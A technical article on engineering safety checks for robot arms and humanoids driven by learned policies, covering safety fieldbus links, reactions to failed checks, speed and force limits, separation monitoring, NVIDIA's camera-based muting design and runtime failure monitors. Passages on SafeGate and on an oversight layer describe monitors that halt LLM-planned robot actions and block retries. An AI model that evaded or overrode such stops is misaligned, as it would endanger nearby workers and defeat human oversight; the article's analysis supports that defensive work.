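Suppose the robot that hands over the steel bracket has a scanner and a safety PLC connected by PROFIsafe, while the policy computer sends setpoints over ordinary Ethernet.

A flipped bit in a safety message could change the limits signal from 0 to 1 and select the normal speed limits while the worker is next to the arm. The CRC would no longer match, so the robot would reject the message. PROFIsafe does not detect a flipped bit in a setpoint. Ethernet's own checksum catches most errors on the cable, but if the bit flips in the policy computer's memory before the computer calculates that checksum, the wrong value arrives with a valid checksum. The robot then has to rely on range and motion limits.

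A replayed safety frame is just as easy to detect. If a switch stores a message that selects the normal limits and delivers it again after the worker has stepped closer, the CRC test fails because the monitoring number has changed. An old setpoint has no such protection unless the developer has added a counter or a capture time.

The safety devices may not detect deliberate replay or forgery, because a CRC involves no secret key and an attacker who knows the connection's settings can calculate a valid one. Trask's claim that the devices would detect both accidental and intentional tampering is therefore too strong for intentional tampering. IEC 61784-3 doesn't cover security and calls for additional measures against unauthorised access. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International recommends keeping PROFIsafe networks inside closed zones behind firewalls.

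If the policy computer crashes, the safety PLC and the arm continue to exchange safety messages without it. The PROFIsafe watchdog therefore doesn't trip, and an ordinary command watchdog has to stop the arm. On an EtherCAT robot whose developer also used the policy computer to route the FSoE frames, a crash of the whole computer would interrupt the safety messages and bring the devices to a safe state, typically after 100 milliseconds. But if only the inference program hung, the routing program could keep forwarding valid frames indefinitely.

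When the policy is confidently wrong, both links still work correctly. The scanner detects the worker and the PLC selects the reduced limits, so the bracket presses into the worker's forearm more slowly, which may prevent a serious injury. But the scanner can't stop the arm whenever someone is within reach, because the worker has to be there to take the bracket.

### NVIDIA's safety links

In 2026, NVIDIA brought safety communication closer to the computers that run learned policies. Its IGX Thor computer combines a graphics processor with a "functional safety island", a separate set of processors with its own power supply and clocks. Edge Safety Link connects the computer to safety-rated sensors and actuators. According to NVIDIA, developers can implement FSoE, PROFIsafe or the similar CIP Safety on top of this link, which is not itself a fieldbus protocol.

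In June, NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics, a set of safety hardware and software. The launch included Edge Safety Link, and NVIDIA named acontis as its partner for EtherCAT and FSoE. The base software is available for early access. The launch also covered outside-in monitoring, which uses fixed cameras around the workplace.

The Holoscan Sensor Bridge connects cameras, other sensors and actuators to IGX Thor over Ethernet. NVIDIA offers an end-to-end SIL 2 safety protocol for it, along with encryption and device authentication, neither of which a CRC can provide. This could help with some of the stale-image faults that an ordinary camera connection lets through, such as old images delivered from a network buffer.

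## What should the robot do when a check fails?

When a check finds a bad setpoint, the arm is usually already moving, so the software can't just discard the setpoint. It has to replace it, change it or stop the arm. Each reaction suits some faults and creates its own hazard.

| Reaction | Faults it suits | Hazard it can create |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the command and keep the last one | One malformed or corrupted message | The arm halts and then jumps, or continues at an old velocity |
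| Clamp each joint to its limit | A slight excess on one joint | The tool leaves its intended path |
| Scale the whole motion | A slight excess on any joint | The arm falls behind the gripper commands |
| Brake along a planned profile | Missing or stale commands, repeated violations | The arm travels further before it stops |
| Stop and remove power | A failed motion controller or drive | A load drops, or a balancing robot falls |

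After rejecting one bad command, a checker can also reject the good ones that follow. Suppose a joint moves 0.04 radians per control tick, and the checker allows at most 0.05 between a new target and the last one it accepted. After it rejects one corrupted target, the next good target is 0.08 radians away, so the checker rejects that too. The gap grows with every tick, and the joint stays where it is. Allowing 0.05 radians for each tick since the last accepted target would fix this, but the joint would then have to cover two steps in one tick, so the client should spread the extra movement over several ticks. Franka's interface avoids the standstill by extrapolating over lost packets. With either method, the arm should brake after a few rejections in a row.

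### Limiting joints separately bends the path

Suppose an arm with two 0.4-metre links is moving its tool straight outwards. The shoulder is at 60 degrees and the elbow at −120 degrees, so the tool is 0.4 metres in front of the shoulder. The policy commands a step of −0.05 radians at the shoulder and +0.10 at the elbow, but the limit is 0.05 radians per joint.

Clamping shortens only the elbow's step. Uniform scaling multiplies both steps by the same factor

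$$s = \min\left(1,\ \min_i \frac{\Delta_{max}}{|\Delta q_i|}\right)$$

where $\Delta q_i$ is the requested step of joint $i$ and $\Delta_{max}$ is the limit. Here $s$ is 0.5.

| | Shoulder | Elbow | Tool moves outwards | Tool moves sideways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commanded | −0.050 rad | +0.100 rad | 34 mm | 0 mm |
| Clamped separately | −0.050 rad | +0.050 rad | 17 mm | 10 mm |
| Scaled together | −0.025 rad | +0.050 rad | 17 mm | 0 mm |

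The clamped motion is about 30 degrees off course. If the policy sends ten such offsets in one chunk, the tool ends up 14 centimetres to one side, which in the bracket handover could put it at the worker's wrist instead of their palm. *Prism-GRPO* scales all the joints together for this reason, and PickNik's velocity controllers in MoveIt Pro do the same with speeds and accelerations.

Scaling can make the gripper release too early, though. With $s$ at 0.5, the arm covers only half the intended distance by the end of the chunk. If the gripper is exempt from scaling, as in *Prism-GRPO*, a release command in that chunk still arrives on schedule, and the bracket drops short of the worker's hand. Slowing the playback of the whole chunk, including the gripper commands, is safer.

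The checker should reject a nonsensical value before scaling or clamping the command. If a corrupted message commands one joint to move 90 radians, either method moves that joint at the highest permitted speed, and scaling also reduces the other joints' steps to almost nothing.

### Faults behind a silent clamp

Clamping can hide a fault for weeks if the program doesn't report when it clamps a command. Suppose a normalisation error makes every offset three times too large. Without a clamp, the robot would probably stop on the first fast movement, and somebody would look for the cause. With a clamp, the motion controller receives only valid commands, so the arm keeps moving, much of the time at its limit, and drifts off course. Some handovers may still succeed, so the developer may blame the policy for the failures.

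The program should therefore record both the requested and the transmitted command, and count how often they differ. A single difference is little evidence of a fault, because good runs also reach the limits occasionally. But if good runs clip 1% of steps and today's run clips 60%, the arm should stop. The developer has to measure the normal rate over whole runs, because a fast movement can clip several steps in a row.

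Altered commands also affect what the policy does next. A policy trained on demonstrations is trained mostly on the positions those demonstrations passed through. If a clamp or filter moves the arm somewhere else, the next camera image is unlike the training images and the policy's output becomes less predictable.

### Braking along the policy's own path

In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) compared a filter that can change the robot's path with one that only slows the robot along it.

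The first was a control barrier function. It uses a safety margin $h$, such as the distance to a person, and allows only commands that satisfy

$$\dot{h} \geq -\alpha(h)$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which the margin changes and $\alpha$ is a function that increases with $h$. With $\alpha(h) = 2h$ per second, for example, the arm may approach at 0.6 m/s when it is 30 centimetres away but only 0.1 m/s at 5 centimetres. The filter picks the permitted command closest to the policy's, and that command may lead sideways around the person.

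The second filter, PACS, turns each action chunk into a smooth trajectory through the policy's waypoints. At every safety step, it takes the next short piece of that trajectory, adds a braking motion along the same path, and checks the result against everywhere the person could move in that time. If the motion is safe, the arm executes the next piece. If not, the arm follows the last braking motion that passed, so it always has a verified way to stop. The policy receives camera images and joint angles but no velocities, so a slow or stationary arm doesn't give it unusual inputs.

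A real Franka FR3 sorting blocks beside a person completed 80% of trials with PACS and 43% with the control barrier function. In simulation, the averages were about 70% and 4%. The simulated robot completed 91% of trials with an ordinary controller and no filter, but 70% with PACS's trajectories and the braking switched off. The drop therefore came from converting tool motions into joint motions, and braking had almost no effect on the completion rate. Römer and colleagues tested only one barrier-function design, so the gap may differ for others.

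*PC-Diffuser* (2026) applies the same idea to driving. Its filter keeps the planned steering and changes only the acceleration, because a steering correction could make the car drift towards the next lane.

An arm that stays on its path can wait indefinitely in front of a box that blocks it, and Römer and colleagues leave replanning around such obstacles to future work. A stopped arm also doesn't move out of the way of a person who walks into it.

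MoveIt Pro brakes the robot without modeling the person. Its velocity controllers stop the robot if no command arrives within the default timeout of 0.2 seconds. In every cycle, they also check whether a joint braking at its maximum rate would still stop before its soft position limit. The default margin for this check is 0.02 radians.

Developers can easily mistake other actions for a controlled stop. When software deactivates a MoveIt Pro controller, the controller releases the hardware without commanding the arm to hold its position, so the robot's driver determines what the arm does next. The stop button in the web interface takes effect only when the task program reaches its next update. PickNik, MoveIt Pro's developer, leaves the emergency stop to a physical circuit that cuts drive power independently of the software.

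### A pinned arm or a hot load

Stopping is the wrong reaction if the robot arm has already trapped somebody. Suppose the robot has pressed a worker's forearm against the bench, and the last target is 20 millimetres beyond the point of contact. If the robot arm behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 3,000 newtons per metre, it pushes with 60 newtons while the controller holds that target. Replacing the target with the measured position relieves most of the force. Removing power may not free the worker, because the joint brakes can lock the robot arm in place. The installation therefore needs either a way to release the robot arm by hand or a short retreat that the developer has already tested, back along the path the arm came by.

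It is better to prevent the robot from trapping a person in the first place. For a robot that takes a block from a person's hand, Römer and colleagues limited the robot's kinetic energy to 0.265 joules where the hand could move away freely and to 0.014 joules where the robot could clamp it. With an effective moving mass of 3 kilograms, those limits correspond to speeds of 0.42 and 0.10 m/s, so a handover above open floor could run about four times as fast as one just above the bench.

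Stopping can be unsafe when the arm is carrying a load. If it stops with a hot casting above a walkway, the casting is still hot and may fall. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, observes that stopping partway through a physical action can create its own risks, and recommends approved exit states for robots that lose permission to continue. In the handover, the robot could stay still if a check fails before the pick, and put the bracket back in the tray if one fails during the crossing. Once the worker has a hand on the bracket, the arm might hold its position and keep the gripper closed until the worker presses a button.

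Gill-Lakhowal also suggests testing a system by withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing its behaviour with the approved exit. Random tests can miss short phases. If a handover takes 8 seconds and the release takes 0.4 seconds of that, a random stop has a 5% chance of landing in the release. It takes 59 tests for a 95% chance of at least one stop during the release, so a developer should also trigger stops in that phase deliberately.

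### Humanoids that fall without power

For a balancing robot, cutting the power can be worse than the fault that prompted it. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, by the chief technology officer of the safety company FORT Robotics, gives the example of a 150-pound (68-kilogram) humanoid that cannot catch itself after an emergency stop removes power. If its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 530 joules, roughly 2,000 times the limit that Römer and colleagues set for an unclamped hand.

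A sound check can still trigger a dangerous reaction. According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the company added an external safety controller to an early version of Digit, its two-legged warehouse robot, and the robot fell when communication with the controller failed. Watchdogs are meant to detect this kind of lost connection. Agility then put a safety PLC inside the robot and added a category 1 stop, which brakes before it cuts the power and also covers lost communication.

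To stay upright during this stop, the robot needs working legs, balance sensors and balance control as well as a working safety PLC. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* gives performance level d for the PLC's safety functions, but the robot may still fall if a fault in the legs, sensors or balance control caused the trip. Agility still keeps its deployed robots behind barriers for this reason.

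Digit 5, which the company unveiled in September 2026, is meant to work without them. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports, based on the company's announcement and a promotional video, that the robot can avoid a person, stop or sit down. Sitting down takes longer than cutting the power, so the robot has to detect people from further away, but once it is low, it has much less distance to fall.

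The standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1, is still a committee draft, so its requirements can change. It will cover industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. Under this definition, loss of power is a possible source of danger. The published scope doesn't prescribe a safe state. It excludes hazards from dangerous loads such as molten metal and acids, and leaves the integration of robots into a workplace to a second part. For now, a manufacturer has to justify its choice of safe state through its own risk assessment.

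### Restarting after a trip

A latching trip keeps the robot stopped until somebody resets it, even if the cause has disappeared. Other trips clear automatically, which is reasonable when the system can measure the cause directly and the robot has behaved correctly. For example, an arm that slowed down because a person came near can speed up again when the person leaves. Machine Design recommends this for crowded areas because it avoids needless manual resets. A trip caused by a single late chunk can also clear automatically, provided the client discards the rest of its queue, resets its filters and requests a fresh camera image.

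A person should inspect the robot after a collision, an emergency stop, an invalid value or a run of similar check failures, because the cause may still be there. Suppose the policy mistakes a forearm for an open palm and presses until the force check stops the arm (one of MoveIt Pro's controllers aborts at 45 newtons by default). If the program retries automatically, the camera shows nearly the same scene and the policy will probably make the same mistake. With one attempt every three seconds, the robot would press into the forearm 20 times a minute, and the force check would appear to have worked each time.

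Resetting the trip should only allow a restart, and the arm should move only after a separate start command. Otherwise a worker who presses reset while leaning over the bench could set the arm moving. The final draft of ISO 10218-1 (ISO, 2024) lists a start/restart interlock separately from the emergency, protective and normal stops.

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, which uses an extreme form of latching for robots that follow plans from a large language model. SafeGate gives each approved task a contract with three kinds of rule. Invariants must hold throughout the task, guards must hold before particular actions, and abort conditions must never become true. A monitor checks the guards and abort conditions before each action, then the invariants and abort conditions after it. After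 any violation, the monitor enters a halt state and rejects every later action, so the planner cannot retry or override the stop.

There is little published evidence on how well the halt works. Obi and colleagues' benchmark of 230 commands tests the decision to accept a task before it starts, and they report their real-robot results only qualitatively. The monitor checks between actions, so if the plan treats "hand over the bracket" as one action, the monitor could find a violation only after the bracket had pressed into the forearm.

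A halt that blocks every action would also block the retreat that frees the worker. Obi and colleagues describe no reset procedure, so an integrator would have to add one that the planner cannot trigger. A person at the robot could then release the arm by hand or start a tested retreat before clearing the halt.

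## What can be checked against the robot's actual movement and surroundings?

A monitor that checks only between actions can miss a bracket pressing into a person's forearm during an action. The safety controller measures the robot's arm throughout the motion and can limit the injury without evaluating the command that caused it.

The harm in a collision depends on how fast the arm moves, how heavy it is, how hard it pushes and what touches the person. The reason for the movement makes no difference. Suppose the safety controller keeps the tool at or below 0.25 m/s and the arm has an effective moving mass of 3 kilograms. The kinetic energy is then at most

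$$E = \tfrac{1}{2} m v^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 3 \times 0.25^2 \approx 0.094\ \text{J}$$

whether the policy mistook a forearm for a palm or the client confused degrees with radians. That is below the 0.265 joules that Römer and colleagues allowed for a hand that can move away, but well above their 0.014 joules for a hand that the robot could clamp.

### Limits on a Universal Robots arm

Universal Robots' joint position limits confine each joint to a range, and the arm slows or stops before a joint reaches the end of its range. Joint speed limits help near singularities, where a small tool movement requires a large joint movement. The tool speed function monitors the tool and the elbow, which covers the whole arm because no section moves faster than its faster end.

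The force function continuously calculates how much torque each joint may apply without exceeding the force limit at the tool or elbow. Momentum (mass times velocity) matters more than force in a brief impact. The stopping functions reduce the arm's speed whenever it would otherwise need too much time or distance to stop.

Universal Robots gives a tolerance for most of these limits. A cautious integrator adds the tolerance to the setting and plans for the total, as in this table with example settings.

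| Limit | Tolerance | Example setting | Value to plan for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint speed | 1.15°/s | 60°/s | 61.15°/s |
| Tool and elbow speed | 50 mm/s | 250 mm/s | 300 mm/s |
| Force at tool and elbow | 25 N | 100 N | 125 N |
| Momentum | 3 kg m/s | 10 kg m/s | 13 kg m/s |
| Stopping time | 50 ms | 300 ms | 350 ms |
| Stopping distance | 40 mm | 150 mm | 190 mm |

The tolerances matter most when the speed limit is low. To stay within the clamped-hand limit, the 3-kilogram arm may move at only about 100 mm/s. With a tolerance of 50 mm/s, the integrator would have to set the limit at 50 mm/s, and the arm would take 20 seconds to cross a metre of bench.

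A safety plane, which is a virtual boundary, can confine that slow speed to the area near the worker. The arm switches to its reduced limits when it is within 2 centimetres of the plane. The switch depends on the arm's measured position, so a policy that misreads the scene can't select the wrong limits.

Each safety function has a probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH) below 1.8 × 10⁻⁷, regardless of its setting. A speed limit of 1.5 m/s is therefore as reliable as one of 0.25 m/s, although it allows 36 times as much kinetic energy.

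### Keeping the arm away from people

Separation monitoring measures the distance to a person and slows or stops the arm before the two can meet. The person may keep walking while the sensor reacts and the arm brakes, so the minimum distance is

$$S = v_h\,(t_r + t_s) + v_r\,t_r + d_s + u$$

where $v_h$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the person and the arm towards each other, $t_r$ is the time from detection to the start of braking, $t_s$ and $d_s$ are the arm's stopping time and distance, and $u$ is the uncertainty of the measurement.

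For example, a person or hand approaching at 2 m/s covers 0.8 metres while an arm moving at 1 m/s takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop. The arm travels 0.1 metres before it starts braking and 0.15 metres while braking. With 0.1 metres for uncertainty, the minimum distance is 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.1 = 1.15 metres. Universal Robots' tolerances on speed, stopping time and stopping distance add nearly 15 centimetres. If the arm moves at only 0.25 m/s and brakes equally hard, the minimum distance falls to 0.48 metres before tolerances, most of it due to the person's own movement.

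The separation monitor should not use the policy's cameras. If one frozen image feeds both, the robot will reach towards where the worker used to stand, and the monitor will keep reporting a safe distance. A safety-rated laser scanner avoids this, but it measures only one plane. A scanner at ankle height detects legs, so the required separation distance has to allow for an outstretched arm.

Cameras with AI could measure the whole body. A white paper by the research institute Fraunhofer IKS describes this as a way to let robots work faster near people, but concludes that technical and legal obstacles still prevent its use in safety-critical settings.

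Separation monitoring can protect the worker while the arm crosses the bench, but not when the worker takes the bracket, because the required distance is then zero and only the limits on speed and force remain. An integrator could keep the worker and the arm apart by having the arm put the bracket in a tray and withdraw before the worker reaches for it.

### Taking over while the arm can still stop

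*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a high-assurance controller can override a high-performance one that engineers have verified less thoroughly. On a robot arm, the learned policy would be the high-performance controller, and a simple braking routine could be the high-assurance one.

The guarantee depends on the trusted controller taking over in time. Engineers work out the recoverable region, the set of positions and speeds from which the trusted controller can keep the robot safe. A small program compares the arm's measured state with this region at regular intervals. It leaves the policy in control only if the arm will still be inside the region at the next check, whatever the policy commands until then.

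For an arm moving straight at an obstacle, the condition is a short calculation. Let $x$ be the distance to the obstacle, $v$ the arm's speed, $T$ the time until the trusted controller can next take over, $a_p$ the greatest acceleration the policy can command and $a_b$ the braking deceleration. The policy may continue if

$$x \ \geq\ vT + \tfrac{1}{2}a_p T^2 + \frac{(v + a_p T)^2}{2a_b}$$

The first two terms are the distance covered before the next check, and the last is the braking distance from the speed reached by then. At 0.5 m/s, with $a_p$ at 9 m/s² (the FR3's tool limit) and $a_b$ at 5 m/s², the arm needs 58 millimetres to stop if the program checks every 20 milliseconds, and 291 millimetres if it checks every 100 milliseconds. Braking immediately from 0.5 m/s would take 25 millimetres.

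On Universal Robots' arms, an external signal can activate a safety plane while the arm is moving. If the signal comes too late for the arm to stop before the plane, the robot brakes within its stopping limits but the tool passes through. For example, if the stopping distance is 150 millimetres and the signal arrives when the tool is 60 millimetres from the plane, the tool travels 90 millimetres past it.

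The calculation is reliable only if the engineer knows the robot's dynamics, where people are, and how fast they could move. If the gripper holds a heavier part than the engineer assumed and the arm brakes at 3 m/s² instead of 5, it needs 89 millimetres to stop instead of 58 and hits the obstacle. If the obstacle is a hand approaching at 0.5 m/s, the arm needs 136 millimetres even with the original load.

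The trusted controller also needs a safe fallback. Braking is usually enough for an arm that is moving freely, but not for one that has pinned somebody or for a humanoid in mid-step. The PACS filter from Römer and colleagues has a safe fallback for an arm.

Where no such calculation exists, the override depends on detecting trouble as it develops. In 1,000 simulated trials, Qin and colleagues tested a separate oversight layer for AI agents that control robots. The layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorized actions, but when conditions drifted during a task, unsafe execution continued in 22.2% of cases, compared with 100% without the layer.

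### NVIDIA's outside-in design

Onboard sensors can't see around corners and can mistake a wall for an obstacle. The outside-in part of NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics, launched in June 2026, supplements these sensors with fixed cameras.

NVIDIA divides the work among four programs. A perception program detects and tracks people and vehicles, and turns their movements into events such as "person entered the trailer". The Safety AI Monitor checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike those in the training data. The Safety Event Integrator combines events from several cameras and discards those that arrive too late. The Safety Decision Maker sends commands to the robot. It can run on the separate safety processors of the IGX Thor computer, which NVIDIA describes as capable of SIL 3.

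One of those commands is muting, which temporarily suspends a protective function. NVIDIA's main example is an autonomous forklift that loads trailers. Inside the trailer, its onboard sensors wrongly detect cargo and walls as obstacles, so it crawls or stops. According to NVIDIA's *Integration Guide*, the decision maker mutes the forklift's safety function if the forklift is in the trailer, the count of people there is zero and nobody is in a restricted area around the gate. If any of these conditions changes, the decision maker restores the function.

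The count of people in the trailer goes up when someone crosses a line into it and down when someone crosses back. If the cameras miss a person walking in, the count stays at zero. Once that person has moved from the restricted area into the trailer, all the conditions for muting are met even though the person is standing in front of the forklift.

Rejecting stale events can lose the same information. NVIDIA's *SEI Configuration* sets the default age limit at 1,000 milliseconds. It is sensible to discard an old "area clear" event, because somebody may have entered since, but dangerous to discard an old "person entered" event, because the person is probably still there. An integrator could let late warnings restore protection but accept only fresh evidence for muting.

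An age limit of one second is also long for a moving person. NVIDIA's second example, still a preview, monitors the distance between a worker and Agility's Digit robot. Digit slows down when the worker is less than 2 metres away and stops when they are less than 1 metre away. A worker moving at 2 m/s can cover 2 metres before the event reporting their position counts as stale.

The printed code for that example has a separate flaw. NVIDIA advises developers to reduce each batch of events to one command, so that a harmless event can't overwrite a critical one. But the example loop sets the command again for every event, so the last event in the batch determines the command. If the batch lists one person at 0.8 metres and then another at 3 metres, the result is "normal operation". Keeping the most restrictive command would fix this.

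Failures inside the system can also be mistaken for an empty room. NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide* explains that the program that receives camera events silently drops malformed messages, so a software mismatch looks the same as no events. If the decision maker stops running, the program that receives its commands takes about 55 seconds to raise a heartbeat fault at the default setting. In the Digit example, that program keeps the last action in force when no new command arrives. If the forklift's controller did the same, its onboard safety could stay muted for most of a minute.

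When the decision maker detects a fault in the safety path, it restores the onboard function and keeps that function active until it receives a release request. NVIDIA tells operators to confirm that the area is clear before requesting release, because the decision maker checks only its own faults and "cannot see the work area". However, restarting the command receiver automatically sends one release request. If the fault has already cleared, the system accepts the request even if nobody has looked into the trailer.

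TÜV Rheinland, a certification company, has inspected the safety concept for the forklift, but NVIDIA's *Release Notes* call version 1.3 of the software an early-access release and warn against using its alpha features in production. NVIDIA's *Known Limitations* restricts the forklift example to a single vehicle because the system may not reliably match a command to the right vehicle when there are several.

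### Tightening limits and relaxing them

The AI application in the Digit example can only slow or stop the robot, so the robot's onboard protection still works if the application misses a person. The forklift application can switch that protection off, so if it misses a person, the last safeguard is lost.

For a speed limit, an AI system that can only tighten it fits the rule

$$v_{limit} = \min(v_{rated},\ v_{AI})$$

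where $v_{rated}$ comes from the safety-rated system. Whatever value the AI produces, the limit never exceeds $v_{rated}$. The same rule works with on/off signals. If normal speed requires both the scanner and the AI to report a clear area, the AI can only add caution. If either report is enough, the AI can overrule the scanner.

IEC 61508 permits both arrangements, as NVIDIA notes in its material on edge computing: AI may implement a safety function or provide additional risk reduction. But an AI system that can relax a limit has to meet the reliability target for the safety function. If people enter the trailer area six times an hour during muted operation and the cameras miss one entry in 10,000, there are 6 × 10⁻⁴ undetected entries per hour. If each one counts as a dangerous failure, the rate is 600 times the upper limit for SIL 2.

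Running the decision maker on SIL 3 hardware doesn't change this number. The hardware makes it unlikely that a correct event will lead to the wrong command, but it can't detect an event that the cameras missed.

AI that only tightens limits can still cause harm, because an unnecessary stop can spill a hot load or trap a hand. The AI can also become part of the safety function. If an integrator raises the rated speed limit from 0.25 to 1 m/s because the AI nearly always slows the arm near people, the worker's safety depends on the AI, even though the rule still applies the lower of the rated limit and the AI's limit.

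If a site needs to mute a vehicle's onboard protection, the permission should expire unless fresh evidence renews it. A forklift could require a new confirmation every 200 milliseconds that the cameras work and that the visible area is empty. A software crash, a broken cable or a dropped message would then restore the protection almost at once. A person in view of the cameras would still be in danger if the neural network failed to recognize them.

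### A blade, a hot drink, a chemical and a slow squeeze

Limits on motion and force work best when a blunt object hits a person. If the gripper holds a blade, a force within the limit can still cause a serious cut. Universal Robots' 25-newton tolerance alone produces a pressure of 125 newtons per square millimetre through a cutting edge 20 millimetres long and 0.01 millimetres wide, compared with 0.025 newtons per square millimetre through a pad of 10 square centimetres.

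DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists padding and the shape of the tool and workpiece among the measures that determine force and pressure. The arm's safety controller can't provide these. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* states that the safety system doesn't protect the end effector (the gripper or tool) or monitor whether it works. A blade therefore needs a physical guard or enough distance from people that it can't reach them.

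With a hot drink, the limit on tool orientation helps. Suppose a cup is 80 millimetres wide and the coffee is 10 millimetres below the rim. It spills at a tilt of about 14 degrees. Universal Robots gives a tolerance of 3 degrees for orientation, so a limit of 10 degrees keeps a cup that the gripper holds firmly within 13. But acceleration tilts the liquid even in a level cup, by an angle

$$\theta = \arctan(a/g)$$

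where $g$ is 9.81 m/s². At 2.5 m/s², the surface tilts by just over 14 degrees, and during a stop at 5 m/s² by 27. The safety stop itself could throw coffee over the worker, so the cup needs a lid. The gripper can also let go at any time, and no limit on the arm prevents that.

A robot that picks up the wrong chemical may move exactly as it would with the right one, but a bottle's position can sometimes indicate what it contains. If the incompatible bottles always stand on one shelf, a safety plane can keep the tool away from it, provided the gap between that shelf and the permitted area is larger than the plane's 40-millimetre tolerance. This fails if somebody puts a bottle back in the wrong place. A separate barcode reader that keeps the dispensing valve closed until the label matches would check the chemical's identity more directly, but it would not detect a mislabelled bottle.

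The safety controller handles slow crushing better. Universal Robots' *Configurable Safety Functions* describes the force limit as protection in clamping situations. The arm also has a separate limit on clamping torque at the wrist, which an integrator can disable. At a contact stiffness of 3,000 newtons per metre and an arm speed of 10 mm/s, the force takes 3.3 seconds to reach 100 newtons. A worker with room to move can usually pull away in that time.

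If the policy commands a steady 90-newton push, the arm never exceeds a 100-newton limit and can hold a worker's forearm against the bench indefinitely. A developer can add a timer that reacts to any unexpected contact lasting more than, say, half a second. When the arm exceeds the force limit, it stops and then backs off slightly. The ordinary controller performs the retreat, and Universal Robots excludes it from the safety function, so the stated reliability covers the stop but not the worker's release.

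### Shared power, clocks and sensors

Two safety channels, as in the Texas Instruments layout, help only if no single event can disable both. When one event disables both, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

Suppose each channel fails unnoticed at a rate $\lambda$ of 10⁻⁶ per hour, a technician tests both every $T$ = 8,760 hours (a year), and a fraction $\beta$ of the failures affects both at once. The rate at which the whole function fails is approximately

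$$PFH \approx \lambda^2 T + \beta\lambda$$

With fully independent channels, the rate is 8.8 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. If 5% of failures are shared, it rises to 5.9 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, nearly seven times as high. Adding a third channel on the same power supply would do little to reduce the rate.

A complete loss of power is often easier to handle than a voltage drop, because most arms have brakes that lock without power. A voltage drop can be worse if both channels keep running and calculate wrong values. For this reason, the safety processors in IGX Thor have their own power and clocks. But in NVIDIA's deployment, an ordinary program on the main processors still passes events to the safety processors and relays their decisions to the robot. If that program crashes, it can cut the robot off from safety processors that still work.

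A test for stale data can fail when two computers' clocks disagree. If the clock on the computer that checks events is two seconds behind the clock on the one that timestamps them, an event that is 2.5 seconds old appears to be half a second old and passes NVIDIA's default limit. NVIDIA's two-computer test setup checks clock synchronization before it starts, and a working installation needs to repeat that check while it runs.

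Shared sensors are harder to avoid. NVIDIA's Safety AI Monitor examines the same camera streams as the perception program. It can detect a dark or blocked image, but if a worker stands behind a pillar, both programs receive a clear image that doesn't show the worker. In the 3D version, which the Digit example requires, events carry the name of a camera group instead of a single camera, so the system doesn't mark them as untrusted when the monitor reports one camera as faulty. Glare can blind two cameras even if they come from different manufacturers, but a laser scanner or a pressure mat fails for different reasons.

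A wrong setting can also make both safety channels miss the same hazard. A Universal Robots arm monitors tool speed at points that the integrator defines. If the integrator enters the length of the gripper but forgets a bracket that sticks out another 20 centimetres, a wrist turning at 2 rad/s can add 0.4 m/s at the bracket's tip that the speed limit doesn't cover. Comparing the two channels doesn't reveal the error, because both use the same wrong length.

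An integrator can look for such dependencies by disturbing each shared part in turn, such as by covering a camera or shifting a clock by two seconds, and checking whether another protection still stops the arm. To detect a wrong tool length, the integrator can measure the speed at the tip of the bracket with a separate instrument.

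## Can a monitor tell that the policy itself is confidently wrong?

The safety controller can measure how fast the steel bracket moves and how hard it presses, but it cannot detect whether the policy has mistaken a forearm for an open palm. Researchers have therefore built monitors that check the policy's inputs, outputs and progress for signs of failure. These monitors use five main signals.

| Signal | What the monitor compares | What it can miss |
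|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input | The current input with the training data | A wrong choice in a familiar scene |
| Disagreement between chunks | Successive predictions for the same moments | A wrong goal that stays the same |
| Mismatch between image and action | Motion in the image with motion of the arm | An arm that moves exactly as commanded, to the wrong place |
| A second model watching the video | The video with a description of the task | A brief error, or a scene that both models misread |
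| Explicit task rules | The next action with written conditions | A hazard without a rule, or a wrong measurement |

### Unfamiliar inputs

Before a policy computes its actions, its neural network turns the input into long lists of numbers called features. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, collect these features for all the data used to fine-tune a policy. While the robot runs, they measure how far the current features $f$ are from the average $\mu$:

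$$d^2 = (f-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the features normally vary, so a deviation counts for more in a direction where the training data hardly varied.

A policy can succeed even when its input is unfamiliar. In a Stanford dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) simulated two robots closing a box. When the box had unusual proportions, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs, but three monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs raised an alarm in every successful run.

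*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) reduces false alarms by raising an alarm only when the observation is unfamiliar and the policy's actions are uncertain at the same time. This method still predicted 91% of failures. When a failure could endanger people, the paper suggests raising an alarm on either signal alone, which gives earlier warnings but more false alarms.

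A confidently wrong policy may trigger neither signal. Every recorded handover shows the worker's forearm as well as the palm, so a policy can choose the forearm instead of the palm in a completely familiar scene.

### Temporal consistency

Suppose a policy predicts a chunk of 16 actions, the robot executes the first 4, and the policy then predicts another 16. The last 12 actions of the first chunk cover the same time steps as the first 12 of the second. If nothing unexpected has happened, the two predictions for those steps should be similar.

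Comparing one chunk with the next can be misleading, because a policy may have several good ways to do the task and pick between them at random. Agia's method, called STAC, therefore draws many chunks at each inference (256 in the tasks with the most varied solutions) and compares the two sets. One of the statistical distances it uses is the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$D = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)], \qquad k(x,y) = e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/\beta}$$

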